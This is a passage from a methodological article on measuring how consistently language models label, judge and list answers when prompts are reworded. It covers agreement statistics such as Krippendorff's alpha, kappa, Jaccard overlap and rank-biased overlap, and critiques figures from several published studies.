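This is plausible, but the difference between 0.760 and 0.820 does not measure the share of one-point changes, because only kappa is corrected for chance. The two medians may also come from different judges. If a single judge's ratings had the same average and a standard deviation of 1 under both wordings, the average squared difference expected by chance would be 2, so a weighted kappa of 0.82 would require an observed average of 0.36. If 24 of 100 ratings changed, that could mean 20 one-point changes and four two-point changes. A table of changes by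 size would show the actual share of one-point changes.

### Reducing the scale to two levels

Bellibatlu and colleagues also tested how much of the drop in agreement from rewording came from the number of available ratings. They grouped ratings of 4 and 5 as high and 1 to 3 as low, then recalculated paraphrase agreement minus rerun agreement for the 19 judges whose rerun agreement was high enough. The average difference shrank from −0.181 to −0.074, a reduction of 59%.

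On a five-point scale, any change in rating counts as a disagreement. In the two-level version, only a change across the boundary between 3 and 4 counts, so a summary that moves from 4 to 5 or from 2 to 3 is treated as unchanged. More than half of the apparent sensitivity on coherence therefore depended on distinctions that the two-level version leaves out. Coherence still had the largest difference of the four tasks, but it was about 1.3 times that of factuality with two levels, compared with about three times with five.

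Another cut point could give a different result because it would count different changes. If every change were by one point, each would cross exactly one of the four boundaries, and the disagreement at the four cut points would add up to 0.181. The boundary between 3 and 4 accounts for 0.074, leaving 0.107 for the other three, an average of about 0.036, which is less than the 0.057 for factuality. Changes of two or more points cross several boundaries and would raise these figures, but coherence might well not have the most disagreement at every cut point. A researcher with a real pass mark should use it as the cut point. Without one, it is better to report results for all four.

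The result also limits what we can conclude from stable yes/no answers, because a judge may become less certain of a yes without changing its answer to no. As Bellibatlu and colleagues point out, the small effect on their relevance task could mean either that judges are stable or that two options are too coarse to reveal a change.

Exact agreement is hard to compare between scales of different lengths for the same reason. *PersistBench* (2026) had three judges rate 30 samples. All three gave the same rating on 40% of samples with a five-point scale and 13% with a ten-point scale, but the spread of their ratings, adjusted for scale length, rose only from 0.073 to 0.088.

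### Are a model's scores ordinal or interval?

If a model rates replies from 1 to 10, interval alpha treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 8 to 9. Researchers disagree about this assumption. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) treats scores from 1 to 5 as interval data, while *Rating Roulette* treats five-point ratings as ordinal.

The way models use numbers gives reason to doubt that equal gaps between scores reflect equal differences in judgment. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) asked judges for scores from 0 to 100, and four scores (45, 65, 75 and 85) made up 70% of one DeepSeek judge's answers. If the judge uses these as four successive grades, the step from 45 to 65 may mean no more than the step from 75 to 85. Its interval distance is still four times as large, because interval distance is the square of the difference between scores.

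Vaugrante and Hagendorff found another problem when they compared a scale from 1 to 7 with one from −3 to 3. Both have seven points, so a consistent judge's ratings should be exactly four lower on the second scale. But when converted by adding four, toxicity ratings from the second scale averaged 0.31 points higher than those from the first. The researchers suggest that judges treat 0 as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint. A harmless sentence might then get a 0, which converts to a 4 out of 7.

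One reason to use interval alpha is that many researchers later average the scores, and averaging also treats equal numerical gaps as equal. Interval alpha is also closely related to the intraclass correlation, which *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) recommends over Pearson's correlation for judges' scores. If only the order matters, ordinal alpha is the better choice. If the score leads to a pass or a fail, the researcher can convert each rating accordingly and use nominal alpha. With a pass mark of 4, nominal alpha for the five summaries is 0.64.

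### Unused ratings and ties

Unused ratings do not affect ordinal alpha. If no answer is a 5, the distance between 4 and 6 depends only on how many 4s and 6s there are, so renaming every 6 as a 5 leaves ordinal alpha unchanged. The same renaming would change interval alpha, because 4 and 6 are two points apart even when no answer is a 5.

When a model uses only two ratings, nominal, ordinal and interval alpha are identical, because there is only one possible distance between different answers and it cancels out of the ratio. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of 15 Thai law essays either 3.5 or 7.5, on a scale that allowed half points. If another wording switched some scores between those two values, no version of alpha would reflect that each change was four points.

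Tied ratings cause no special difficulty for ordinal alpha. The distance between two answers is the squared difference in their ranks, where all the answers are ranked together and tied answers share their average rank. Other rank statistics can be more sensitive to the treatment of ties. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared judges' scores with people's ratings on a five-point scale, many of them at the top. Spearman's rank correlation was 0.40 without a full correction for ties, and Kendall's tau was 0.15 with the correction. They attribute the difference to the ties, but tau is typically about a third lower than Spearman's correlation even without ties, so the change of statistic probably explains part of it.

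Alpha can still be low when many ratings tie at the top of the scale, just as it can when yes/no answers are skewed. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) warns that ordinal alpha can fall to 0 or below on such ratings.

### Answers that do not lie on the scale

Some answer sets include an option such as "tie", "neither" or "cannot judge". *Rating Roulette* places a tie midway between a win for one model and a win for the other. If the two models win equally often, the ordinal distance between opposite wins is four times the distance between a win and a tie. This placement is reasonable if a tie means the replies are equally good.

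"Neither reply is acceptable" is different because it does not indicate which reply is better and does not belong between them. Similarly, "cannot judge" does not belong between 2 and 4 on a rating scale. Coding it as 3 would make it look like a moderate opinion, and coding it as 0 would make it look like a very low rating. It is clearer to calculate nominal alpha for whether the model gave a rating, then ordinal or interval alpha for the ratings it gave, and to report the number of missing ratings with the second alpha.

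Researchers can also define their own distances for alpha. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) groups five escalation options into tiers and counts only disagreements between tiers. A researcher could similarly set a fixed distance between "cannot judge" and every rating. The choice of distances affects alpha, so it needs a reason based on the task, such as the cost of sending an unrated item to a person.

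### Choosing the distance before seeing the results

Alpha for the five summaries is 0.08, 0.80 or 0.81, depending on the distance. A researcher who calculates all three and reports only the highest can make almost total disagreement on exact ratings look like good agreement. Researchers can prevent this by choosing the distance in advance, based on how the scores will be used.

The choice of distance can also change which model looks better. Bedemariam and colleagues had people and models rate how well the parts of machine-written summaries fitted together. Titan Express agreed with people more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did under nominal alpha (0.41 against 0.35), but less under ordinal alpha (0.49 against 0.60).

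Software packages define "ordinal" differently, so a study that names its distance should also give the formula, or the package and its version. Hughes (2021) lists the ordinal distance in *krippendorffsalpha*, a package for the statistical language R, as the squared difference between ranks, with neighbouring ranks equally far apart. For ratings coded 1 to 5, this is the same as the interval distance. One of Krippendorff's data sets has an ordinal alpha of 0.815 under his definition but 0.849 under this one.

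### Comparing models that use the scale differently

Two models can change their ratings equally often and by the same amount, yet have very different alphas. In the following invented example, each model changes 20% of its ratings when the prompt is reworded, and the overall mix of ratings stays the same. The alphas are for large samples.

| Judge | Ratings used, in equal shares | Size of each change | Average change over all items | Ordinal and interval alpha |
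|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 1 point | 0.2 points | 0.95 |
| Y | 4 and 5 | 1 point | 0.2 points | 0.60 |
| Z | 1 and 5 | 4 points | 0.8 points | 0.60 |

Judge Y has a much lower alpha than judge X, although paraphrasing the prompt changes their ratings by the same amount. Y gives only 4s and 5s, so a one-point change reverses the only distinction it makes. That reversal matters to someone who wants to find the best summaries, but not to someone who needs to reject any summary below 3. Y and Z have the same alpha, although Z's ratings change by four times as much.

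Judge models differ in how they use a rating scale. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared judges with workers' own ratings and found that Llama gave nearly constant scores. Its alpha across wordings would therefore depend on the few scores that differed. In *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots respond to users' emotional attachment, one of the two judges rarely gave a 0, and its average score was about twice the other's. The two judges ranked the tested models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. But in one set of 24 planned comparisons, 22 were statistically significant with one judge's scores and 12 with the other's.

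Ordinal alphas are even harder to compare across models because their distances come from each model's own ratings. A change from 3 to 4 can count heavily for a model that gives many 3s and 4s, and hardly at all for one that seldom uses them. A researcher can calculate one set of distances from all the models' ratings combined, or use interval distances, which do not depend on the sample. But the alphas are still not fully comparable, because each model's expected disagreement depends on how widely it spreads its ratings. X and Y would have different interval alphas for this reason alone. The average absolute change in scale points is a more direct way to compare how far a rewording moves each model's ratings, as long as all the models used the same scale and rated the same items.

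## What have studies of annotation and judging found?

Published figures for a model's agreement with itself across differently worded prompts range from chance level to about 0.9. Much of this variation comes from the task. Agreement tends to be high when a text contains clear evidence for one answer, and low when the answer is a matter of degree or the model has to guess. The figures also depend on the model, the number of malformed answers and the statistic used.

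### Twelve labelling tasks

Barrie and colleagues first posted their study of the Prompt Stability Score in 2024 and revised it in May 2026. The study covers six data sets and about 3.1 million annotations. Each data set has two tasks, and the researchers expected one to be harder because its categories are less clear-cut or its texts are harder to judge.

| Texts | Easier task | Harder task | Unstable under close paraphrases |
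|---|---|---|---|
| US senators' tweets | Author's party | Populist language or not | Neither |
| British party manifestos | Left-wing or right-wing | Position from 1 to 10 | Neither |
| Tweets about Donald Trump | For or against | For, against or neither | Both |
| Survey answers on the country's most important issue | Six categories | Twelve categories | Both |
| *New York Times* articles | Tone of articles up to 1,000 words | Tone of articles of any length | Both |
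| Voter profiles | Biden or Trump, from eight facts | Biden or Trump, from six facts | Harder task only |

The researchers had the model label up to 500 texts per task. It labeled each text 30 times with the same prompt, then once with each of the ten wordings generated at each of the 25 paraphrasing temperatures. They treat an alpha of 0.8 as a rough guide to good agreement.

Agreement across reruns was high for most tasks. The researchers identify seven of the twelve tasks (marked in the table's last column) on which alpha fell below 0.8 or varied widely even when the paraphrases were still close to the original prompt. A task's expected difficulty was a poor predictor of whether it was among the seven. They include deciding whether a tweet is for or against Trump, but not the seemingly harder task of detecting populist language.

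The shorter voter profiles leave out the voter's party and ideology, and the prompt tells the model to guess if it does not know. They had the lowest alpha of all twelve tasks when the same prompt was rerun, so rewording did not cause the low alpha. The model may have too little information. It may also guess the same candidate for nearly everyone, which would lower alpha even if few answers changed. Raw agreement would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports only alpha.

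The survey answers, which average about two tokens, had a different problem. The model had to reply with a code number, such as 48 for coronavirus or 15 for Europe, but it often replied with something else. Barrie and colleagues removed every answer that was not in the required format, then cut each run or temperature to the same number of answers. Alpha rose sharply for both survey tasks, across reruns and across wordings, but barely rose for the shorter voter profiles. The researchers conclude that malformed output caused most of the instability in the survey tasks.

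That is a reasonable conclusion, though dropping malformed answers can make a model look more consistent than it is if it produces them mostly on difficult texts. The repair also weakens the study's finding that, before filtering, labels were less stable with twelve categories than with six. The researchers attribute this difference to finer, overlapping categories, but some of it may have come from the longer list of codes.

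The prompt for the news tasks is flawed because the instruction offers only positive and negative labels, while the answer format also allows neutral. The paraphrasing model reworded the instruction but did not change the answer format, so every version probably contained some form of this conflict. A paraphrase that stresses the choice between positive and negative could easily produce fewer neutral labels.

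The model's ratings on the ten-point manifesto scale were very stable across reruns, although the researchers had expected this task to be harder than choosing between left and right. They calculated alpha with interval distance, which penalizes small differences less than large ones, so the high alpha does not mean that the model gave the same number each time.

All these results come from GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. In an appendix, Barrie and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to rerun the four tasks with the lowest agreement after filtering: both news tasks, the three-way Trump task and the shorter voter profiles. GPT-4o mini was more stable than GPT-3.5 on all of them except the voter profiles, where it was about as stable. They also compared GPT-4o with a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on the left-right manifesto task. DeepSeek's answers agreed less across reruns, and their agreement fell much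 faster as the paraphrases moved away from the original. None of these models is current, so the study is a better guide to what causes instability than to how stable today's models are.

### Judges under five wordings

Subasic and colleagues at Upwork found lower agreement when models judged other models' output. They tested five models with five prompt wordings on 33 combinations of data set and task (825 conditions). They set the temperature to nearly 0. Fleiss's kappa averaged 0.40 across the five wordings, compared with 0.89 when they ran each model five times on 100 samples without changing the prompt.

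| Task | Answer | Average kappa across wordings | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer grounded in the evidence? | 1 to 5 | 0.69 | 0.55–0.90 |
| Is the answer correct? | 1 to 5 | 0.47 | 0.20–0.85 |
| Is the reply interesting? | yes or no | 0.39 | 0.15–0.55 |
| Is the reply specific? | yes or no | 0.39 | 0.23–0.55 |
| Do two texts share the same content? | 1 to 5 | 0.39 | 0.23–0.54 |
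| Is the reply understandable? | yes or no | 0.31 | 0.15–0.60 |
| Overall quality of a reply | 1 to 10 | 0.28 | 0.20–0.42 |
| Is the reply of good quality? | yes or no | 0.26 | 0.16–0.41 |

Agreement was highest on the two tasks that compare an answer with evidence or a known correct answer. No model was stable on every task. GPT-oss-120B had a kappa of 0.85 on correctness but 0.15 on whether a reply is interesting, and Kimi-K2.5 had 0.90 on groundedness but 0.15 on whether a reply is understandable. A judge that is stable on one task therefore may not be stable on another.

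The kappas for ratings probably exaggerate the disagreement, because Fleiss's kappa ignores how far apart two ratings are. Krippendorff's alpha can count a small change in rating as a smaller disagreement, but the researchers seem to have used the nominal distance for ratings as well, since the average alpha for ratings, 0.28, equals the average kappa.

### Yes/no judgments

Subasic and colleagues found that all five wordings produced the same answer on 32% of items in yes/no tasks and 14% in the others, but their text gives a lower kappa for yes/no tasks (0.21, against 0.28 for the others). They call the percentages "overlap", which for yes/no tasks must mean that all five answers matched. At least four of the ten pairs among five yes/no answers always match, so the share of matching pairs could not be below 40%. Answers match by chance more often when there are only two options, which raises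 the percentage for yes/no tasks, and kappa corrects for this.

Kappa can also be low because nearly all answers are the same, but that is not the main reason here. If 68% of items have at least one dissenting answer, between 27% and 41% of all pairs of answers to the same item differ, which is a lot for a yes/no question.

The researchers nevertheless call yes/no tasks highly stable and advise against using several wordings for them, because the default wording matched the majority answer in 94.7% of cases. This is hard to reconcile with all five wordings agreeing on only 32% of items. When they disagree, at most four of the five match the majority, so the average wording can match it on no more than 86% of items. Either the default wording matches the majority much more often than the other four do, or the 94.7% and 32% figures come from different data. It is safer to check the advice on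 one's own task before relying on it.

### Two averages for the same result

The paper gives two values for its main result. The average kappa in the table of results by task is 0.40, but the text reports that agreement fell from 0.89 to 0.24. The text also gives a range of 0.0 to 0.7 for agreement, while entries in the table run from 0.15 to 0.90.

The three summary-rating tasks missing from the table cannot explain the difference. None of them is a yes/no task, and the table's four yes/no rows average 0.34, not 0.21. If every combination of data set and task counts equally, the missing tasks would need an average kappa of about −0.43 to bring the average for tasks other than yes/no down to 0.28, but Fleiss's kappa cannot go below −0.25 with five wordings.

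The text says that only two combinations, both correctness tasks, exceeded a kappa of 0.61 on average. This also conflicts with the groundedness average of 0.69 over three data sets, since at least one of those must be above 0.61. The value of 0.40 is better documented because the rows of the table average to it. Either value is far below the 0.89 for reruns.

### Do people vary less than models?

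Subasic and colleagues conclude that model judges vary more than people do. Their human annotators, who worked from the same reworded instructions, had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.80, twice the models' average. However, the paper describes the human coefficients as "normalized to 0–1" without explaining how or stating whether the model coefficients were treated the same way.

Kappa can be negative, so one way to normalize it is to add 1 and divide by 2. If the human value of 0.80 was normalized this way, the ordinary kappa would be 0.60, and the gap between people and models would be 0.20 instead of 0.40. The human alpha of 0.63 adds to the doubt, because alpha and Fleiss's kappa should be almost equal for complete nominal data. The paper does not establish that the human and model values are on the same scale, so the size of the gap is unknown.

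Earlier studies of people offer a firmer comparison because they measured how much agreement fell when the guidelines changed. Subasic and colleagues cite one in which rewording the guidelines lowered kappa between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72, and another with a drop of about 0.11. The models' kappa was about 0.49 lower across rewordings than across reruns. Some of that drop comes from wordings that changed the criteria, as in the prompts for overall quality. But kappa also dropped by an average of 0.20 for groundedness, where all five wordings ask whether the evidence supports the answer. The models seem more sensitive to wording than the people in those studies, though the tasks were different.

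Sampling temperature can affect agreement as much as the wording of the prompt. At a temperature of 0.7, kappa across reruns of an unchanged prompt was only 0.39, about the same as across five wordings at a temperature near 0.

### Opinion questions and moral dilemmas

Two smaller studies reworded the question instead of the instruction. In *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) asked five models 200 opinion questions, with five paraphrases of each question. The models ran at temperature 0 and had to answer yes, no or neither.

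The main measure is the share of answers that match the most common answer to the same question. It was about 90% or 91% for DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and lower for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. With five yes-or-no answers per question, the measure cannot fall below 60%. A question scores 80% if its answers split four to one and 60% if they split three to two, so an average of 90% means that roughly a quarter to a half of the questions received more than one answer.

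Cohen's kappa between the answers to the original questions and to the paraphrases separates the models more sharply:

| Model | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.665 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.642 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 0.638 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.312 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.307 |

Alhetelah and Ahmad interpret the two low values as greater sensitivity to paraphrasing. But Llama and GPT-3.5 may instead have answered mostly yes or mostly no, since the two models matched each other on 92.9% of prompts. That imbalance would lower their kappas even if they changed few answers. The paper does not report how often each model answered yes, so readers cannot tell from the kappas alone which explanation is right.

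Some of the paraphrases also change the question. For example, one question is whether governments should eliminate university tuition fees, and a supposed paraphrase is whether it would be fair to make university accessible without financial burden. Someone could consistently answer no to the first and yes to the second.

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, first posted in 2024, is an early example of the same approach. Its paraphrase test covered two Llama 3 models in 14 languages. Each dilemma asked which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. On 75.9% of samples, at least four of the five paraphrases got the same answer, about twice the 37.5% that fair coin tosses would produce. The larger model was more consistent. The result is mainly of historical interest now, but it shows that models could be much more consistent than chance and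 still change many of their answers when questions without a correct answer were reworded.

### Inter-Prompt Reliability

Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, proposes a measure called Inter-Prompt Reliability, which consists of the average and standard deviation of the raw agreement between each pair of wordings. The standard deviation is useful because twenty wordings that all agree moderately well can have the same average as a set in which most agree closely and a few differ from the rest.

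Liu tested GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B with 20 wordings at temperature 0. One task was to sort 500 questions from the TREC data set by the kind of answer they call for, such as a number, a location or a person. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% depending on the wording, and Llama's from 39.2% to 75.6%.

These ranges limit how often the wordings can agree. If one wording is right on 80.8% of questions and another on 54.6%, their labels must differ on at least 26.2% of questions. For Llama, the best and worst wordings must differ on at least 36.4%. GPT-4o mini was most accurate when told to examine the meaning of the question and identify the type of answer, and least accurate when asked what kind of answer the person asking the question would expect. Ten of the wordings were formal and ten conversational, but accuracy differed little between the two styles. GPT-4o mini averaged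 73.7% with the formal wordings and 69.9% with the conversational ones.

The other task was to rate the truth of 1,200 political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact on a six-level scale. Liu reports much less variation between wordings here and concludes that tasks that depend on factual knowledge are more stable than those that depend on interpretation.

The comparison is not fair, however, because Liu measures agreement differently for graded labels. Two answers one level apart count as 80% agreement, while two different labels on the TREC questions count as zero. A model that picked one of the six levels at random would still have an average agreement of 0.61 on the graded measure, compared with 0.17 for six unordered categories. PolitiFact could therefore look more stable even if the model changed its label just as often. An exact-match or chance-corrected score for both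 tasks would show whether the difference is real.

### Voting across wordings

Liu suggests taking the majority label across several wordings. With ten wordings instead of one, the standard deviation of agreement fell by 90% and average accuracy rose by about 9%. The gain in accuracy is stronger evidence than the drop in standard deviation. If the groups of ten come from the same pool of twenty, any two groups share five wordings on average, so their majority labels would tend to match anyway.

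Subasic and colleagues also combined their five wordings and compared the results with human scores on three data sets. The table shows the correlations:

| Method | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default wording alone | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Average of five wordings | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Majority answer, omitting items without one | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Majority answer, or the average where there is none | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

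The researchers favour using the majority answer and omitting items without one, but this method has an advantage in comparisons with the others because it drops the items on which the wordings disagree most, which are probably the hardest to judge. In tasks with more than two possible answers, more than half of the wordings agreed in only 58.7% of cases, so the method can leave a large share of items without a score. Using the average to fill in the missing scores gives better results than plain averaging on one data set and worse results on two.

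Averaging helped on all three data sets and gave every item a score. The researchers did not compare the different wordings with five sampled runs of a single wording, so the experiment does not show that varying the wording caused the gains. They acknowledge that the gains may partly come from repeated judging.

### Is the sensitivity an artifact of scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score answers. A model may give the right answer under every wording but phrase it differently, and a rigid scoring program then marks some versions wrong. They tested seven models on six question sets with twelve prompt templates each. They scored the answers both with conventional programs and with a language model that checked whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

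The difference was largest on multiple-choice questions, where the conventional program compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options instead of scoring a written reply. With this method, the accuracy of Gemma 2, a small open model, on the science questions in ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With a language model as the scorer, the standard deviation was about half a point. Using a language model also made the ranking of four open models much more consistent between templates, raising the average rank correlation from 0.30 to 0.92.

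On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the conventional program could recognise equivalent formulas, and rankings were equally consistent with both methods, at about 0.96. This supports the argument, because apparent sensitivity was small when the program could recognise a correct answer in different forms.

A model's overall accuracy can stay stable across templates while its individual answers change. People checked Gemma 2's replies to 50 of the ARC-Challenge questions under all twelve templates. Its overall accuracy barely varied, but on seven of the 50 questions it was right under some templates and wrong under others. The same happened on 48% of the sampled questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Fleiss's kappa for correctness across templates ranged from 0.67 to 0.79 on the six question sets. Hua and colleagues take these results as evidence of minimal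 variation, but they are also evidence that a fair number of answers changed. The check may understate the changes, because it counts two different wrong answers as agreement.

The argument also applies only partly to labelling and judging. When a model must answer yes or no, or give a number from 1 to 5, the label is the whole answer, so a scoring program cannot mistake a no for a differently phrased yes. Malformed answers can still produce the artifact, as they did with the survey codes in Barrie and colleagues' study, but researchers can count them. After the same filtering, the news tasks and the three-way Trump task were still among the least stable, so malformed answers do not explain their instability.

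Hua and colleagues rely on a language model to decide whether answers are correct, but Subasic and colleagues found a kappa of only 0.47 when they reworded a similar correctness prompt. The tasks differ, since one requires a simple match and the other a rating from 1 to 5. Hua and colleagues found nearly the same results with two scoring models, and human annotators largely agreed with the scores. But both models received the same instructions, so the comparison does not show how rewording those instructions would affect the scores.

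The findings are compatible if some tasks have more borderline items than others. A model that knows the answer to a science question will usually give it however the question is worded. There is no fixed answer to whether a reply is interesting, and a slight change in the prompt's emphasis can change the model's judgment.

### What counts as high agreement?

Many researchers judge alpha by two cut-offs that Krippendorff proposed for content analysis. Data with an alpha of at least 0.800 count as reliable, data between 0.667 and 0.800 support only tentative conclusions, and anything lower is unreliable. An alpha of 0.800 means that the observed disagreement is one fifth of what chance would produce, and 0.667 means that it is one third.

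The cut-offs for alpha were meant for human coders who work separately from the same instructions. When one model produces all the answers, an alpha of 0.80 is weaker evidence because it does not show that another model or a person would assign the same labels.

The trolley-problem study describes its kappa of 0.56 as moderate agreement and the answers as relatively consistent. That kappa would be too low for Subasic and colleagues, who require at least 0.61 for a valid annotation study.

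A fixed cut-off can also separate results that hardly differ. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) compared 46 model configurations with human coding of 150 synthetic interviews about refugees' needs. They measured agreement with people rather than across wordings, but sorted the models by the same cut-offs. GPT-5.4 mini, with an alpha of 0.672, was in the tentative group, and a version of Gemma 4, with 0.664, was in the unreliable group. With 150 interviews, one more disagreement lowers alpha by about 0.008, so the two results differ by roughly one interview. The paper also puts a configuration of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the tentative group, although its alpha of 0.651 is below the paper's cut-off for that group.

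Agreement across reruns of the same prompt is a better baseline than the cut-offs for judging the effect of wording. If alpha is 0.70 across wordings and 0.72 across reruns, the researcher should look at the sampling settings, the categories or the model before changing the prompt again. If alpha is still 0.70 across wordings but 0.98 across reruns, the wording is the problem. The cut-offs would put both cases in the tentative group because alpha across wordings is the same.

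Human agreement under reworded guidelines indicates how much variation the task itself produces. If rewording lowers agreement among people as well as models, the category probably needs a clearer definition. The comparison is sound only if people and models judge the same items under the same wordings and the researcher calculates the same coefficient for both on the same scale.

The acceptable level of agreement also depends on the consequences of a wrong decision. Suppose a model screens 10,000 posts and flags about 20% of them. Rewording the prompt changes 1,000 of the labels, which gives an alpha of about 0.69. If 550 posts lose their flag and 450 gain one, the share of flagged posts changes by only one percentage point. A researcher who wants to estimate that share may find this acceptable. A platform that removes flagged posts would make a different decision about 1,000 posts because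 of the prompt's wording.

Some errors are also more serious than others. Marston and colleagues gave a model full credit for identifying an interviewee's main need, half credit for an important but secondary need, 0.15 for a topic the interviewee merely mentioned, and none for an unrelated or unusable answer. GPT-5.4 and o4-mini had the same alpha, 0.899, but scored 95.2% and 91.5% on this measure, partly because about 2% of o4-mini's answers were unusable, while none of GPT-5.4's were.

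## How does Jaccard overlap compare answers that are lists?

When a model answers with a list, such as the five best accounting programs or the twenty genes most worth testing, its answers under two wordings can be partly the same. Jaccard overlap measures how much they have in common. The botanist Paul Jaccard published it in 1901, in a comparison of the plants growing in parts of the Alps and the Jura. For two lists,

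J = number of shared elements / number of distinct elements

J is 0 when the lists have no element in common and 1 when they contain exactly the same elements.

### Calculating the overlap

Suppose a model recommends products P, Q, R, S and T under wording A, and P, Q, R, U and V under wording B. The lists share three products and contain seven distinct ones, so their Jaccard overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. This is lower than the 60% of each list that appears in the other, because each replacement reduces the number of shared products by one and increases the number of distinct products by one.

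For two lists of the same length, the share of each list that also appears in the other is 2J/(1 + J). For lists of five, the two measures compare as follows:

| Shared elements | Share of each list | J |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0% | 0.00 |

Replacing one product in five lowers J to 0.67, which a reader could easily mistake for a third of the list having changed.

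With more than two wordings, the researcher calculates J for each pair of wordings, averages the pairs within each item, and then averages over the items. If wording C produces P, Q, R, S and U, its list shares four products with each of the other two lists, so J is 0.67 for both new pairs. The average for this item is (0.43 + 0.67 + 0.67)/3 = 0.59. Averaging within items first gives every item the same weight, even if one has three wordings (three pairs) and another has ten (45 pairs).

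Some researchers instead divide the number of elements that all the lists share by the number of distinct elements. Here, all the lists share P, Q and R out of seven distinct products, which gives 0.43. Like unanimity for labels, this figure can't be compared between studies that use different numbers of wordings.

The conversion to a share of the list is exact for a single pair but not for an average. If half the pairs of lists are identical and the other half have nothing in common, the average J is 0.50, which converts to 67%, but the lists share only 50% of their elements on average.

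### Lists of different lengths

If a model names five options under one wording and 20 under another, and the longer list includes all five, J is 5/20, or 0.25. This is the highest possible value for lists of these lengths, because J never exceeds the shorter length divided by the longer. The *overlap coefficient* divides the number of shared elements by the length of the shorter list, so here it is 5/5, or 1.

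The two measures can differ widely on the same data. *LoCo* (2026), a paper on image recognition, used both to compare the links in "compatibility graphs" that four language models generated from the same prompt. J ranged from 0.36 to 0.70, and the overlap coefficient from 0.80 to 0.94. If a pair of sets has a J of 0.36 and an overlap coefficient of at least 0.80, the larger set has at least twice as many links as the smaller. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore probably came from some models listing more links than others.

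A high overlap coefficient can also mislead. If a model selects every option in the candidate pool under one wording, the coefficient is 1 whatever it selects under the other. The coefficient can also be high when one wording makes the model list four times as many options, a change that matters to anyone who has to follow up every option. Reporting J, the overlap coefficient and the average list length under each wording lets readers tell whether options were replaced or added.

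### Order within the list

J does not depend on the order of the elements. If a model recommends P first and T last under one wording and reverses the list under another, J is still 1. This is appropriate when someone will use every element, but someone who buys only the first product would get a different one under each wording.

*Rank-biased overlap*, which Webber, Moffat and Zobel introduced in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* (2010), gives more weight to agreement near the top. At each depth *d*, the researcher finds the share of the first *d* elements that the two lists have in common, *A*_d. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, give a formula equivalent to

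RBO = (1 − *p*)(*A*₁ + *pA*₂ + *p*²*A*₃ + …)

The researcher chooses the persistence *p*, a number between 0 and 1. A lower value puts more weight on the top of the list. For example, *A*₁ has a weight of 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and 0.3 when *p* is 0.7.

Two lists of five that differ only in the order of their first two elements share no elements at depth 1 and share all of them at every later depth, so their rank-biased overlap is 0.90 with a persistence of 0.9 and 0.70 with a persistence of 0.7. If the lists differ only in the order of their last two elements, the values are 0.98 and 0.97. These figures are extrapolated, meaning they assume that the agreement at depth 5 would continue if the lists were longer.

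In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent 200 prompts to the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times each for Germany and for the United States. Two answers from the same service to the same prompt had an average J of 0.60 and named the same first element 68% of the time. J ignores order, so it is always 1 for two lists with exactly the same elements, but the order differed in 21.5% of such pairs and the first element in 8.1%.

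The average rank-biased overlap was 0.69. This is higher than J, but the two measures use different denominators, so the difference does not mean that the order was more stable than the contents. For example, two lists of five that share three elements have a J of 3/7, or 0.43, but an agreement at depth 5 of 3/5, or 0.60.

Scores from different versions of rank-biased overlap are not comparable either. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, used a persistence of 0.9 and ended the sum at the length of the shorter list, without extrapolation. Under this version, two identical lists of five score only 0.41 (1 − 0.9⁵). For the sources that AI search services cited on consecutive days, they found a rank-biased overlap of 0.21 to 0.26 and a J of 0.34 to 0.42. They interpret the lower values as a sign that the order changes as well as the contents, but this version can be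 lower than J even when the order never changes.

Rank-biased overlap is useful only if the order of the list is meaningful. If the prompt asks for an alphabetical list, two answers that share most of their elements will usually have them in the same order, whatever the model's priorities.

### Overlap by chance

Petković, Škrlj and colleagues point out in *Fuzzy Jaccard Index* (2020) that J has no correction for chance. Suppose a model picks 20 options at random from a pool of 40 under each wording. Each option in the first list has a one in two chance of being in the second, so the lists share about 10 of about 30 distinct options, and J is about 0.33. With a pool of 1,000, two random lists of 20 share 0.4 options on average, and J is about 0.01.

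For lists of *k* options from a pool of *n*, the approximate chance level is

*k* / (2*n* − *k*)

*Probabilistic, statistical and algorithmic aspects of the similarity of texts* (2015) gives an exact formula that also covers lists of different lengths. Random selection from a pool of 40 options would produce a J of 0.33, but with a pool of 1,000, the same J means the lists share about 25 times as many options as expected by chance.

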